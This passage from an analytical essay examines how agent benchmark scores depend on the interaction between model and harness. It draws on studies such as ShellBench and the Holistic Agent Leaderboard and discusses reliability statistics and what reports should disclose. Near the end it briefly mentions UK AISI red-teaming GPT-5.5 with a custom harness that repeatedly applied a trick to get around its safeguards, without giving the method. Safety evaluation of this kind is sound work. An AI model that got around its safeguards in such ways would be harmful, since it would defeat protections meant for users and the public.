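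A ranking can reverse only if the model and harness interact, because otherwise the gap between the models would be the same in both harnesses. But even a large interaction may leave the ranking unchanged. Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored 37.4% in Codex and 41.9% in Claude Code, so replacing Fable with Sonnet in the table gives an interaction of 13.8 points. Astra still leads in both harnesses because it is much stronger than Sonnet.

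Run-to-run variance is very unlikely to explain the 12.3 points. Repeats of one ShellBench configuration had a median standard deviation of 2.0 points. With three repeats averaged per configuration, the standard error is about 1.6 points for the gap between two configurations and 2.3 points for the interaction, which has twice the variance because it combines four scores instead of two. Detecting an interaction therefore takes twice as many runs per configuration as detecting a simple difference of the same size. With the median noise in the KTH experiment, detecting a two-point interaction takes 18 runs per task in each configuration, compared with nine for a simple difference.

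These standard errors apply only to the same 100 tasks, and anyone who searches a large table for a striking pair will find one. Still, the pattern extends beyond Astra and Fable. All three OpenAI models in ShellBench scored 6.2 to 10.4 points higher in Codex than in Claude Code, and all three Anthropic models scored 0.5 to 4.5 points higher in Claude Code.

For larger designs, Wang, Zhao and Ding (2026), in *MedicalHarness*, write the score of model m in harness h on repeat r as

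yₘₕᵣ = μ + αₘ + βₕ + γₘₕ + εₘₕᵣ

where μ is the overall average, αₘ is the model's main effect, βₕ is the harness's main effect, γₘₕ is the interaction, and εₘₕᵣ is the deviation of one repeat from the average for its configuration. In the table above, the main effects alone would predict 61.6% for Astra in Codex. It scored 64.7%, so γ is about 3.1 points for this pairing. If every model runs equally often in every harness, the squared sizes of the four parts add up to the total variation, and each part has a definite share. Without repeats, a tester can't separate γ from ε.

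Wang and colleagues ran five open-weight models in five harnesses on 107 medical tasks, three times each, for a total of 8,025 runs. They served all the models locally with the same software, so changing the harness did not change how a model was served. The harness and its interaction with the model together accounted for about a quarter of the variation in scores. The harness's effect depended on the type of task. Google's Gemma4-26B retrieved 49% of the required facts from long patient histories when run in ZeroClaw and 77% when run in Codex, but on clinical calculations it scored only 0.08 and 0.09 out of 1 in those harnesses.

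Main effects and interactions depend on which models and harnesses are in the test. *Harness-Bench* (2026) compares ten models in seven harnesses on 274 tasks. Leaving out one model, Qwen3.8, changes the interaction between GLM-5.3-Flash and the Goose harness from +4.62 to +1.92 points, although GLM's results stay the same.

### Testing each model only in its native harness

Suppose Koc and colleagues had tested each model only in its developer's harness. They would have two scores, 64.7% for Astra in Codex and 63.0% for Fable in Claude Code, and a gap of 1.7 points. The other two scores allow two equally valid accounts of this gap:

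- In Codex, Astra is 4.7 points better than Fable, but Fable gains 3.0 points from using Claude Code instead.
- In Claude Code, Astra is 7.6 points worse than Fable, but Astra gains 9.3 points from using Codex instead.

Both accounts add up to 1.7 points, but a different model is better in each. Running the two native configurations a thousand times would measure the gap more precisely but would not help to explain it, because that requires results from the two configurations that nobody tested.

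A common harness for all the models, such as PI in the biology test by Wintermute and colleagues, lets testers compare the models with each other. Some combinations of model and harness still go untested, because each native harness runs only its developer's models.

ShellBench suggests that models don't reliably perform best in their own developer's harness. Five of the 12 models scored highest in Claude Code, but only one of those, Sonnet 5.5, is from Anthropic. Of the six models from OpenAI and Anthropic, only Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna did best in their developer's harness.

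### Five models in two harnesses each

*From Evidence to Action* uses a partly crossed design of this kind. Its benchmark, SafeActBench, tests whether agents establish the relevant facts before taking consequential actions, such as issuing a refund. The common harness uses UK AISI's Inspect software. The main comparison covers 570 cases with three runs each.

| Model and its own harness | Own harness | Inspect | Difference | 95% interval |
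|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5, Claude Code | 62.6% | 58.4% | +4.2 | −0.7 to +9.1 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Codex | 60.7% | 56.0% | +4.7 | 0.0 to +9.5 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, DSH | 57.9% | 53.5% | +4.4 | +1.1 to +7.9 |
| Qwen3.8-Flash, Qwen Code | 62.1% | 59.3% | +2.8 | −1.2 to +6.8 |
| GLM-5.2, ZCode | 28.6% | 35.4% | −6.8 | −11.2 to −2.5 |

Only the intervals for DeepSeek and GLM clearly exclude zero. The intervals come from resampling whole cases, so they describe how far the differences might extend to similar cases. The evidence is stronger for these 570 cases, because each model's difference kept the same sign in all three repeats. Qwen, for example, scored 3.0, 2.6 and 2.8 points higher in Qwen Code. So Qwen Code was probably better on this benchmark, but it might not be on a new set of cases.

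DeepSeek's gain and GLM's loss are not strictly evidence of an interaction between model and harness, because the two models moved to different harnesses. ZCode might be a poor harness for any model on these tasks, or just a poor match for GLM. Running DeepSeek in ZCode and GLM in DSH would help distinguish these possibilities.

Harnesses with similar totals can also differ on many individual cases. The study counted a case as solved if at least two of the three runs succeeded. Qwen's outcome differed between its two harnesses on 134 of the 570 cases (23.5%). Qwen solved 75 of these only in Qwen Code and 59 only in Inspect, so the differences mostly cancelled in the average.

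Some of the 134 disagreements must be chance. The study doesn't report how often two sets of three runs in the *same* harness would disagree, but its repeats allow a rough estimate. Total scores varied by only about 0.4 points between repeats, which implies that few cases had an uncertain outcome. Two sets of three runs should therefore disagree by chance on about a dozen cases at most, so most of the 134 disagreements seem to come from the harness. A company using Qwen in one of these harnesses could switch to another, see almost the same success rate, and find that many tasks that used to work now fail.

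A supplementary experiment added a similar layer to several harnesses. The layer prompts the agent to list its open questions, choose which records to look up, and cite its evidence before acting. On the 570 cases, it raised Qwen's success rate in Qwen Code from 62.1% to 73.7% but lowered Claude's in Claude Code from 62.6% to 53.5%. A developer who tested the layer only with Qwen might have wrongly concluded that it helps in general. Because each model still ran in its own harness, the opposite results could come from the models, the harnesses or both.

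### The argument that harness variance dominates

In *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*, Zhang and colleagues (a different team from the one that studied ComtradeBench) argue that the harness often affects scores more than the model does. They call this the Binding Constraint Thesis. It applies only to long tasks and to leading models of comparable ability. The argument has five steps:

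1. Every agent score is the joint product of a model and a harness.
2. Reliability over a long task depends on feedback, which the harness controls. It determines whether the agent keeps making progress, how fast relevant information drops out of the context, and how many steps pass before the model learns of an error.
3. Therefore, when models are of similar ability, scores often vary at least as much between harnesses as between models.
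4. Harnesses also affect models differently, so a ranking from one harness may not hold in another.
5. Benchmark scores are therefore valid for comparing models only if testers disclose the harness and either lock it, using the same one for every model, or vary it in a crossed design.

It is hard to dispute that an agent's score depends on both its model and its harness. The claim that feedback depends on the harness is weaker, since models also differ in how well they use the same error message. Even if feedback depended entirely on the harness, this would not show that harnesses cause much variance in scores in practice. If all the popular harnesses passed on errors promptly and kept the important information, they would control the agent equally well, and scores would hardly differ between them.

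Zhang and colleagues first cite public leaderboards as evidence for the thesis. On SWE-bench Pro, a coding test, six leading models scored within 4.9 points of each other in the same harness, while Claude Opus 4.5 rose by 9.5 points, from 45.9% to 55.4%, when it moved to Claude Code. They concede that this evidence is observational, because different teams built the harnesses with different budgets. Public results from Agents' Last Exam show the opposite pattern. According to *What Does a Harness Buy?*, one model's scores spanned 4.9 points across five harnesses, while the scores of 12 models in a single harness spanned 16.8 points.

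The restriction to comparable models could make the thesis hard to refute. Zhang and colleagues say that a crossed experiment could refute it by finding more variance between models than between harnesses. But a defender could always reply that the models were not comparable, because a large gap in scores is the usual sign of a gap in ability. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that they have no independent test of comparability, and that the leaderboard scores they use instead also depend on the harness.

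The restriction is still reasonable, because people who consult a leaderboard are usually choosing between the top models.

### The grid of three models and three harnesses

To test the thesis directly, Zhang and colleagues ran three models in three harnesses on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, with two runs of every task. They built the harnesses in increasing order of sophistication:

- The minimal harness keeps the full history, returns raw error messages, and does not retry failed tools.
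- The improved harness summarises old steps, retrieves relevant ones, offers fewer tools, and retries temporary failures.
- The full harness adds checks after every step, detects repeated actions, and can return to an earlier state.

| Success rate (%) | GPT-5.4 | Kimi K2.6 | GLM-5.1 | Variance across models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal harness | 55.0 | 52.0 | 52.5 | 1.72 |
| Improved harness | 58.5 | 59.0 | 56.5 | 1.17 |
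| Full harness | 63.5 | 60.5 | 65.5 | 4.22 |
| Variance across harnesses | 12.17 | 13.72 | 29.56 | |

The variance across harnesses averages 18.48 squared points and the variance across models 2.37, so the ratio is 7.8.

Wang and colleagues prove that both averages in this ratio include the interaction between model and harness, so the ratio does not compare main effects alone. In this grid, the harness's main effect contributes 16.7 squared points, the model's main effect 0.6, and the interaction, including noise, 1.8. Adding the interaction to each main effect gives the reported 18.5 and 2.4. About three quarters of the "model variance" is therefore interaction or noise, and the ratio of the main effects alone would be about 30. By either measure, the harness has a much larger effect than the model in this grid.

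The researchers' choice of models and harnesses made it likely that the harness would affect scores more than the model. They selected three models with almost identical scores on a coding leaderboard (45.4, 45.3 and 44.6) and designed the harnesses to differ in the features they expected to matter. Leaving out the minimal harness cuts the ratio of harness effect to model effect from 7.8 to 3.3. Adding a fourth model that scored about nine points below the others in every harness would reduce the ratio to 1.

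Small differences between models could also be noise. The two runs of each configuration never differ by more than one point, which suggests otherwise. Noise of this size would add only about 0.1 to the variance between models, far too little to explain the model variance of 2.37. But the noise in the KTH experiment and in ShellBench implies a standard deviation of about 3.4 points for a single run of 100 tasks. With that much noise, the variance between three equally good models would average almost 4, even if each score were the mean of two runs.

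The close agreement between the runs is therefore surprising. With the usual amount of noise, the two runs in every one of the nine pairs would score within one point of each other less than once in 100,000 attempts. The repeats in *From Evidence to Action* suggest that agents can be steadier than usual, but Zhang and colleagues don't discuss why the runs agree so closely. Results for each task would show whether the two runs in a pair solved the same tasks or only a similar number of them.

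The harness effect doesn't depend on this question. The average score rose by 10 points from the minimal to the full harness, about five standard errors even with the larger noise estimate. For these models and tasks, improving a bare harness clearly raised scores more than switching models did. The exact ratio between the two effects is much less certain, because its denominator is small and may be inflated by noise.

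The grid also contains six ranking reversals in nine comparisons, each of which checks whether two models change order between two harnesses. Six is the maximum, because any two models must rank in the same order on at least two of the three harnesses. But random rankings would produce 4.5 reversals on average, so the count alone is weak evidence of an interaction between model and harness. Three of the six reversals depend on leads of half a percentage point, or one success in 200. In the first of the two runs, the models were tied in these cases, and only three reversals occurred.

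### Twelve models in five harnesses

Koc and colleagues reach nearly the opposite conclusion from far more data. ShellBench covers 12 models, five harnesses and 53,100 runs. The researchers compare harnesses using only the 11 models that ran in all five. They did not run the twelfth, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, in Hermes because they would have had to modify that harness.

The models' average pass rates ranged from 18.8% to 62.5%, while the harnesses' averages ranged from 42.9% to 45.2%. The model accounted for 95.7% of the variation between configurations, the harness for 0.4%, and the interaction between the two for 4.0%. Judging by the published standard deviations, run-to-run noise made up about an eighth of the interaction.

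The choice of model also mattered much more for safety than the choice of harness. The share of runs that failed at least one of ShellBench's safety criteria ranged from 9.4% (GPT-6 Astra) to 24.4% (DeepSeek V4 Pro). The model explained 75.5% of the variation in these failure rates and the harness 4.7%.

In tests by Koc and colleagues, harnesses often changed the results of individual models. Muse Wonder Full, a model from Meta, scored 56.0% in PI and 38.1% in Claude Code, which moved it from fourth place to tenth. The median model's scores spanned 6.2 points across the five harnesses. The paper's conclusion that the harness had little effect on performance or safety is true of the averages, but averaging over models hides such changes, because a harness that lowers one model's score may raise another's.

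Some of the largest changes occurred because runs left no files and so failed automatically. In Claude Code, this happened in 18.9% of Muse Wonder Full's runs and 13.1% of runs with Google's Gemini 4 Carbon. Gemini's rate in Codex was only 1.3%, and that difference is enough to explain why it failed safety criteria in 27.3% of its runs in Claude Code but only 15.6% in Codex. Astra almost always left files in Claude Code, so its drop there must have another cause. Astra and the other two OpenAI models made between 144% and 184% more tool calls in Claude Code than their averages, but the study doesn't show whether this lowered their scores.

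The effect of a harness can also depend on settings such as reasoning effort. At its lowest reasoning effort, Gemini scored about 61% in both PI and Codex. At its highest, its score fell to 46.0% in PI but rose to 64.0% in Codex. Testing only at the lowest effort would have missed this difference.

Percentage points can also make weak models look less sensitive to the harness than they are. GPT-6 Luna's success rate fell by 6.2 points between Codex and Claude Code, a loss of 29% of its successes. Astra's fell by 9.3 points, a loss of 14%. Testers should therefore look at relative changes as well before concluding whether strong or weak models depend more on their harness.

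### The authors' ties to OpenClaw

Six of the study's authors maintain OpenClaw, one of the five harnesses tested, and the lead author, Vincent Koc, works at the OpenClaw Foundation. OpenClaw has the highest average pass rate, but it leads PI by only 0.01 points, and four of the five harnesses are within 0.2 points of each other.

The ranking of the harnesses depends on the grading criteria. When Koc and colleagues removed the criteria about naming sources and avoiding outdated information, Codex rose from fourth place to first and OpenClaw fell from first to fourth. The criteria about sources seem to favor OpenClaw. In the dinner-party task, GPT-6.1 Sol failed eight of nine runs in Codex solely because it left out a source, compared with one of nine in OpenClaw.

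These ties are a good reason to ignore OpenClaw's first place, but they hardly affect the main result, because the harness averages remain within 3 points of each other under the alternative grading. The researchers also publish results unfavourable to OpenClaw, which was the slowest harness and the most expensive on average.

The judge, GPT-6.1 Sol, may also bias the results. It was one of the models tested, and Podivilov and colleagues found that judges can prefer agents from their own family. Such a preference could easily change the order of the top three models, which are only 1.1 points apart, but it could not explain the gap of more than 40 points between the best and worst models.

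### Why both results can hold

ShellBench compares strong models with weak ones in five finished products, while the grid by Zhang and colleagues compares three similar models in harnesses that range from bare to elaborate. ShellBench's data show how much the importance of the model depends on which models are tested.

The table divides the variation in each comparison into three parts. The last column gives the ratio Zhang and colleagues use, which is the variance across harnesses divided by the variance across models. Koc and colleagues report the shares for 11 models and for five models, and the other figures are calculated from the published scores.

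| Comparison | Model | Harness | Interaction and noise | Harness-to-model ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ShellBench, 11 models | 95.7% | 0.4% | 4.0% | 0.04 |
| ShellBench, top five models | 65.6% | 16.5% | 17.9% | 0.4 |
| ShellBench, top three models | 2% | 55% | 43% | 2.2 |
| Grid by Zhang and colleagues | 3% | 88% | 10% | 7.8 |

Among all 11 models in ShellBench, the variance across models is about 23 times the variance across harnesses. Among the three leaders, the variance across harnesses is twice as large. The three models' averages differ by only 1.1 points, while their combined average ranges from 57.2% in Claude Code to 64.9% in Hermes. The results for these three models support the thesis.

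The choice of harnesses matters just as much. Without Claude Code, the ratio for the three leaders falls from 2.2 to 1.0, because most of the variation came from the two OpenAI models' low scores in that harness. For someone who would never run an OpenAI model in Claude Code, the model and the harness therefore matter about equally.

Whether the harness matters more than the model depends on which models and harnesses are being compared. A company choosing between a cheap, weak model and an expensive, strong one should expect the model to matter more. If it has narrowed the choice to the three best models, it should test them in the harnesses it might use, because the differences between harnesses may be larger than those between the models.

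*Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026), another crossed study, fits a statistical model to the scores of eight AI models and four harnesses on many benchmarks, and finds that the range between models is 5.2 times the range between harnesses. But its formula has separate terms for the model and the harness and none for their interaction, so a harness that raised the scores of half the models by ten points and lowered the rest by ten would appear to have no effect.

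Studies that test for interactions between model and harness have found them. *What Does a Harness Buy?* cites a preregistered comparison on GAIA in which the interaction was statistically significant. *When Agents Fail* (2026), a study of several agent benchmarks, reports that changing the harness can reverse the ranking of models within a single benchmark. It recommends OpenCode, an open-source harness, to users who want one harness for several models, because OpenCode's results came closest overall to each model's best. It advises users who have already chosen a model to look at that model's own results.

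## Whether a score describes the model or the deployed system

Whether GPT-6 Astra or Claude Fable 5.2 did better on ShellBench depends on what the comparison is for. Koc and colleagues found that Astra passed 64.7% of runs in Codex and 55.4% in Claude Code, while Fable passed 60.0% in Codex and 63.0% in Claude Code. People could use these scores to support four different claims, each of which needs a different kind of test.

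| Claim | Answer from the four scores | Test that supports the claim |
|---|---|---|
| How a product behaves | Astra in Codex passes 64.7% of runs | Repeated runs of the configuration that users get |
| How models rank in one locked harness | Astra leads by 4.7 points in Codex, Fable by 7.6 in Claude Code | Every model in the same harness |
| How models rank across harnesses | Fable leads by 1.5 points on average, but the order reverses | Every model in several harnesses |
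| What a model can do at best | Astra reaches 64.7%, Fable 63.0% | The strongest harness and settings that testers can find for each model |

Zhang and colleagues, who argue for disclosing the harness, say that people read a score as a property of the model, a measure of progress in the field, or a description of an agent. They consider only the last reading well defined. That is a little too strict, because a comparison of models in a named harness, such as "Astra leads Fable in Codex", is just as precise. It loses that precision when someone repeats it without naming the harness.

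### A test for each claim

Testers need only one configuration to support a claim about a product. They repeatedly run the model, harness, settings and filters that customers get. The result may no longer hold once the company updates any of these, and it is weak evidence of how the same model would do in another harness.

Testing every model in the same locked harness, such as ARC Prize's Standard harness, gives a valid ranking for that harness, but the ranking may not hold in others.

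To rank models across harnesses, testers need to run every model with every harness (a crossed design). Zhang and colleagues would also keep the tasks, environment and stopping rules the same. Testers still have to decide which harnesses the ranking should cover, because an average over commercial products might favour a different model from an average over bare research harnesses.

A model's best possible performance is the hardest thing to measure. *When Agents Fail* ran models in four general-purpose harnesses and rated each harness by how close it came to the model's best result in any of them. A rating of 80 means the harness achieved 80% of the best score, averaged over the benchmarks. But a fifth harness might have done much better, so the best observed score can be well below the model's limit.

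The highest of several noisy scores also tends to overstate how well the top-scoring harness performs. If five harnesses were equally good and their scores had a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the highest score would be 1.7 points too high on average. Testers can avoid this bias by choosing the harness with one set of runs and measuring its score with new ones.

The rating in *When Agents Fail* gives no credit for a solved task if the run ended abnormally. That makes sense for a buyer, who needs the software to finish properly. But a risk assessor should count such runs as successes, because a dangerous result is just as dangerous if the harness crashes afterwards.

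### What risk assessors, buyers and researchers need

A risk assessor who wants to know how much harm a model could enable needs to estimate the model's best performance, because attackers can choose their own harness. A low score in one locked harness is weak evidence of safety. Devstral-2, for example, solved far more coding tasks in nano-agent than in R2E-Gym. For refusals, the assessor should look at the harness in which the model gives the most harmful help, which would be DrugAgent for GPT-5.2 and the chemistry requests. To assess the risk from ordinary use of a released product, the assessor also needs a test of that product with its filters on.

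Buyers mostly need to know how the product behaves on tasks like their own. A company that has built its own harness should keep that harness fixed while comparing the models it might use. An average over other companies' harnesses is much less relevant to either of them.

A researcher who claims that a training method makes models better agents needs results from several harnesses, because an improvement in one could come from the model fitting that harness better. The KTH experiment is a small example of such evidence, because it tested DeepSWE-preview both in its training harness and in a new one.

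### The objection that the separation is artificial

Some people object to separating the model from the harness at all. The argument has three premises:

1. Users always encounter a model inside a harness, so only the combination has effects in the world.
2. A test should describe the thing that has those effects.
3. The benefit of a harness depends on the model, so nobody can split a score into a part from the model and a part from the harness.

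If all three are true, a score for "the model itself" describes nothing that anyone uses, and testers should only compare complete agents.

Zhang and colleagues accept that this describes deployment correctly, but reply that comparing models is a different task from describing a product and requires isolating what the model contributes. Zhu and colleagues make the same distinction and compare the model to a graphics chip. The chip can't run a benchmark without a motherboard, memory and a driver, but reviewers still learn something about it by testing every chip in the same computer.

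People often replace the model and keep the harness, or replace the harness and keep the model. For instance, a company may plan to move its own harness to a cheaper model and want to know beforehand how much worse its agent will get. A test that only measures complete products can't help much with that decision.

Testing chips in one reference computer is useful to people with other computers only if the chips that are faster in it are usually faster in others. The equivalent assumption fails for Astra and Fable, whose ranking reverses between Codex and Claude Code. Zhu and colleagues recommend a neutral harness that no developer designed for its own models. This removes one source of unfairness, but a neutral harness can still suit some models better than others.

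They also argue that running a competitor's model in a product such as Claude Code mainly shows how well the model tolerates software designed for a different model. ShellBench offers limited support for this, since only two of the six OpenAI and Anthropic models did best in their own developer's harness.

Zhu and colleagues compare a controlled test to a written exam and say that a candidate who fails is unlikely to succeed in practice. Devstral-2 is a counterexample, because anyone who saw only its R2E-Gym results would have badly underestimated it.

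Despite this objection, it is still helpful to call one model better than another if it wins in nearly every harness. When the order keeps changing from one harness to another, testers can only rank configurations. Which case applies to a given set of models has to be tested.

### Reliability as a share of variance

Generalizability theory offers a way to judge whether a score describes the model or the deployed system. The psychologist Lee Cronbach and colleagues set it out in a 1972 book on measuring behaviour. Suppose several teachers mark essays by the same pupils. A teacher who is strict with everyone lowers all the marks but doesn't change the order of the pupils. A teacher who prefers a certain style of writing does change the order, and the choice of essay question may too. In an agent test, the models are the pupils, the tasks are the questions and the harnesses are the teachers.

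Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, apply the theory to agent leaderboards. They define reliability as the share of the observed variance that belongs to the thing being ranked:

reliability = s_o / (s_o + s_δ)

Here s_o is the variance of the lasting differences between the models (or whatever else the test ranks), and s_δ is the variance of everything else that could change their order. A reliability of 1 means the scores reflect only lasting differences, and 0 means they reflect none. Reliability equals the squared correlation between the observed scores and the scores that unlimited testing would give, so a value of 0.5 corresponds to a correlation of 0.71.

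For ranking models with n_i tasks and n_a harnesses, the formula is

reliability = s_M / (s_M + s_IM/n_i + s_MA/n_a + s_e/(n_i n_a))

- s_M is the variance between models after averaging over tasks and harnesses.
- s_IM is the interaction between task and model, which is large if different models are good at different tasks.
- s_MA is the interaction between model and harness.
- s_e is the remaining variance, which includes run-to-run noise.

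The formula omits the main effect of the harness because a harness that raises every model's score equally does not change the ranking.

### Why more tasks are not enough

As the number of tasks grows, the two terms that contain n_i shrink towards zero. The interaction between model and harness remains, so reliability can't exceed

s_M / (s_M + s_MA/n_a)

If s_M and s_MA are equal, this limit is 1/(1 + 1) = 0.5 with one harness and 1/(1 + 1/4) = 0.8 with four. The next table gives an invented example with s_M = s_MA = 1, s_IM = 2 and s_e = 4.

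| Tasks | Harnesses | Runs per model | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1 | 50 | 0.47 |
| 500 | 1 | 500 | 0.50 |
| Unlimited | 1 | Unlimited | 0.50 |
| 50 | 4 | 200 | 0.76 |
| Unlimited | 4 | Unlimited | 0.80 |

Running 50 tasks in each of four harnesses ranks the models much more reliably than running 500 tasks in one, and it takes fewer than half as many runs.

The calculation changes if the test ranks configurations. A model that works especially well in one harness really is a better choice in that harness, so the interaction counts as a real difference and not as error. The same is true of the harness's main effect, s_A. The only error comes from the choice of tasks and the remaining noise:

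reliability = (s_M + s_A + s_MA) / (s_M + s_A + s_MA + (s_IM + s_IA + s_e)/n_i)

where s_IA is the interaction between task and harness. If s_A is 1 and s_IA is 2 in the invented example, 50 tasks rank the configurations with a reliability of 0.95, although a ranking of the models from one harness has a reliability of only 0.47.

### Results from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard

Hardy and colleagues estimated these variances from 29,923 runs on the nine benchmarks of the Holistic Agent Leaderboard. The data cover 13 harnesses and 54 models, with each reasoning-effort setting counted as a separate model. Because each run either succeeds or fails, they estimated the variances in log-odds, the logarithm of the odds of success. The table gives the median estimates.

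| Benchmark | Ranking configurations | Ranking models | Ranking models, unlimited tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| CORE-Bench Hard | 0.972 | 0.841 | 0.892 |
| SciCode (scientific programming) | 0.975 | 0.811 | 0.840 |
| ScienceAgentBench (data analysis) | 0.987 | 0.628 | 0.683 |
| TAU-bench Airline | 0.944 | 0.572 | 0.669 |
| SWE-bench Verified Mini | 0.993 | 0.543 | 0.552 |
| USACO (programming contests) | 0.994 | 0.375 | 0.377 |
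| GAIA | 0.990 | 0.318 | 0.325 |
| AssistantBench | 0.935 | 0.182 | 0.210 |
| Online-Mind2Web (web navigation) | 0.974 | 0.148 | 0.153 |

Reliability ranged from 0.935 to 0.994 for configurations, but from 0.148 to 0.841 for models. Unlimited tasks would raise the reliability for models only slightly, with the largest gain, 0.097, on TAU-bench Airline. The gain would be 0.005 on Online-Mind2Web, which already has one of the largest sets of tasks.

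Calculating from the published variances with n_a set to 1 gives the same figures for models, so these figures seem to describe a ranking from a single harness. Using more harnesses would make the ranking more reliable, but the number needed varies widely by benchmark. Under the formula for unlimited tasks, reaching a reliability of 0.75 would require two harnesses on TAU-bench Airline, seven on GAIA and 17 on Online-Mind2Web. These numbers are rough because the estimates used to calculate them are uncertain.

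In the analysis, the standard deviation of the main effect across all nine benchmarks was almost the same for models (0.78) and harnesses (0.79). But the 95% interval for harnesses runs from 0.06 to 1.74, so it is unclear whether the harness or the model matters more. The evidence is better that harnesses affect which tasks an agent solves. Hardy and colleagues put the probability at 84% that success on individual tasks depends more on the harness than on the model, after removing the average effect of each.

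### Why reliability depends on the models in the test

Hardy and colleagues stress that a benchmark's reliability depends on the models being compared. If all the models are about equally good, s_M is small and the ranking is unreliable, however well the benchmark is made.

ShellBench shows how large this effect can be. The reliability values below are for a ranking from one harness on the same 100 tasks. They follow from the shares of variation that Koc and colleagues report, together with the shares for the top three models.

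| Models in the ranking | Reliability |
|---|---|
| All 11 | 0.95 |
| Top five | 0.73 |
| Top three | 0 |

The estimate for the top three is zero because their average scores differ by less than expected from interaction and noise alone. One harness is therefore enough to separate strong models from weak ones, but not to identify the best of the top three. With so few models, the exact values are uncertain, but the decline is too large to ignore.

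Safety rankings can also be unreliable because they vary by benchmark. *Safety Under Scaffolding* applied the same theory to four harnesses and four safety benchmarks and estimated the rankings' reliability at only 0.25, with a 95% interval from 0 to 0.88. The interaction between model and benchmark made up about 59% of the random variance, so a model that looked safe on one benchmark often didn't on another. Adding benchmarks would probably help more in that case than adding harnesses. The estimate also depended heavily on which data were included, rising to 0.58 without the benchmark for sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and falling to 0 when the researchers restored results they had excluded.

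### Reliable rankings and reliable scores

A ranking can be reliable even if the scores are not. If a new harness lowers every model's score by ten points, the order stays the same, but some models may fall below a threshold they had passed. A formula for the reliability of scores must therefore count the main effects of the task and the harness as error. Hardy and colleagues found that the leaderboard's data don't support reliable absolute scores for models, and for several benchmarks the reliability stayed near zero even with more tasks.

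This distinction matters most to risk assessors, who often need to know whether a model has reached a certain level of capability, rather than whether it beats a competitor. Applying the threshold to a specific configuration partly solves the problem, because the assessor is then measuring the harness as well as the model. The choice of tasks still matters, since an easier set would raise the score.

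### Cheaper rankings from several benchmarks

For ranking general ability, Hardy and colleagues recommend spreading the tasks over several benchmarks. With the same total number of tasks, they project a reliability of about 0.44 for a single benchmark and 0.75 for all nine. Running the full set costs more than $47,000, but dividing the tasks more evenly would achieve similar reliability for about $19,000. If a reliability of 0.71 is enough, about 14 tasks per benchmark would cost $8,144, the largest projected saving at 83%.

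A check on the existing data supports the idea that most of the tasks add little. The researchers drew 15 random tasks from each benchmark 500 times and compared each sample's model ranking with the full ranking. The average rank correlation was 0.93, but models moved by about four places on average, and a different model came first in 17% of the samples. A short test is therefore adequate for sorting models into rough groups but riskier for choosing a winner. Agreement with the full ranking doesn't show that the full ranking is right.

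Zhang and colleagues are more sceptical about adding benchmarks, because each one may bring its own undisclosed harness and the harnesses' effects may not cancel out. The projections suggest that both teams are partly right. More benchmarks average out a model's advantages on particular kinds of tasks, but they can't remove its advantage in a particular harness if they all use that harness. Based on the published variances, even an unlimited number of benchmarks in one harness would give a reliability of only about 0.82. Using two harnesses on the nine existing benchmarks would give about 0.84, even if each harness ran only half the current number of tasks to keep the total number of runs the same.

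The savings also depend on which benchmarks the tester keeps, and nine that separate the models poorly would not give the same result. CORE-Bench Hard separates the models best, and without it the projected reliability no longer reached the researchers' target range.

### Few harnesses and few repeated runs

Each benchmark in the leaderboard's data has only two or three harnesses, and 11 of the 13 harnesses appear on just one benchmark, so the data provide very little evidence about how models would rank across harnesses in general. On USACO, 13 models form 14 configurations, so just one model ran in both harnesses. The reliability estimate for that benchmark therefore depends heavily on the statistical model's assumptions.

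The intervals are therefore wide. Hardy and colleagues also estimate how well two harnesses would agree on the differences between models on the same tasks. On Online-Mind2Web the estimate is 0.15, with a 95% interval from 0.004 to 0.58, so the ranking could depend almost entirely on the harness, or two harnesses could agree moderately well. On CORE-Bench Hard the estimate is 0.85, with an interval from 0.63 to 0.95, which is much better evidence that the ranking would hold with a different harness.

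Errors in the data may also look like effects of the harness. On TAU-bench Airline, Liu found ungraded Generalist runs, and one harness had test tasks in its worked examples. Both problems could affect the estimated interaction between model and harness. The Generalist is especially important because it links eight of the nine benchmarks.

The data contain few repeated runs of the same model, harness and task. If a model fails a task in one harness and solves it in another, the cause may be chance or a *three-way interaction*, meaning that this model handles this particular task better in the second harness. The researchers can't tell these apart, so they combine them in one term, s_e. They set s_e to π²/3, the standard value for success-or-failure data on the log-odds scale.

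For the reliability of the existing ranking, the distinction makes no difference, because both count as error. It does matter for deciding how to improve the ranking. With K runs of every task in every configuration, the last term of the formula becomes

(s_IMA + s_run/K) / (n_i n_a)

where s_IMA is the three-way interaction and s_run is the run-to-run noise. Repeating runs shrinks only s_run. On TAU-bench Airline, s_e accounts for most of the gain that unlimited tasks would bring. If it is all noise, running the existing 50 tasks many times would bring nearly the same gain without anyone having to write new ones. If it is all three-way interaction, the repeats would bring no gain at all. Running each task at least twice in every configuration would show how much of s_e is noise.

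## What a report should state

Readers can check a claim about an agent only if the report gives enough detail to rule out other explanations for the score. The table lists the details that matter most and the mistake each one prevents.

| What to state | Mistake it prevents |
|---|---|
| The claim that the test should support | Reading a product's score as a ranking of models |
| Model version, reasoning effort and other settings, serving route, filters and any fallback model | Blaming a model for answers that its host cut off, or crediting it with another model's answers |
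| Harness name and version, every change to it, and the machine it ran on | Mistaking a better harness for a better model |
| Tasks, runs per task, budget and dates | Mistaking a lucky run or a silent update for an improvement |
| The number of runs with each type of ending | Mistaking a filter or a crash for a refusal or a lack of ability |
| The result of every model in every harness, before any average | Overlooking a harness that helps one model and hurts another |
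| Intervals, and whether they cover only the same tasks or similar ones too | Assuming that a lead on one set of tasks extends to others |
| Every ranking reversal, with the size of both leads | Naming a best model when the order depends on the harness |
| Records of individual runs | Leaving grading errors where nobody can find them |
| Who paid for, approved or took part in the test | Overlooking an interest in the result |

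A report should state its claim first, because the claim determines which harness is suitable. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) applies this rule to tests of safeguards as well as capabilities. Testers who want to claim that safeguards are robust need a setup like the one a determined attacker would use. UK AISI, for example, built a custom harness for GPT-5.5 that applied the same trick for getting around the safeguards throughout a conversation. Testing with simple prompts alone would have supported only the narrower claim that the safeguards resist such prompts.

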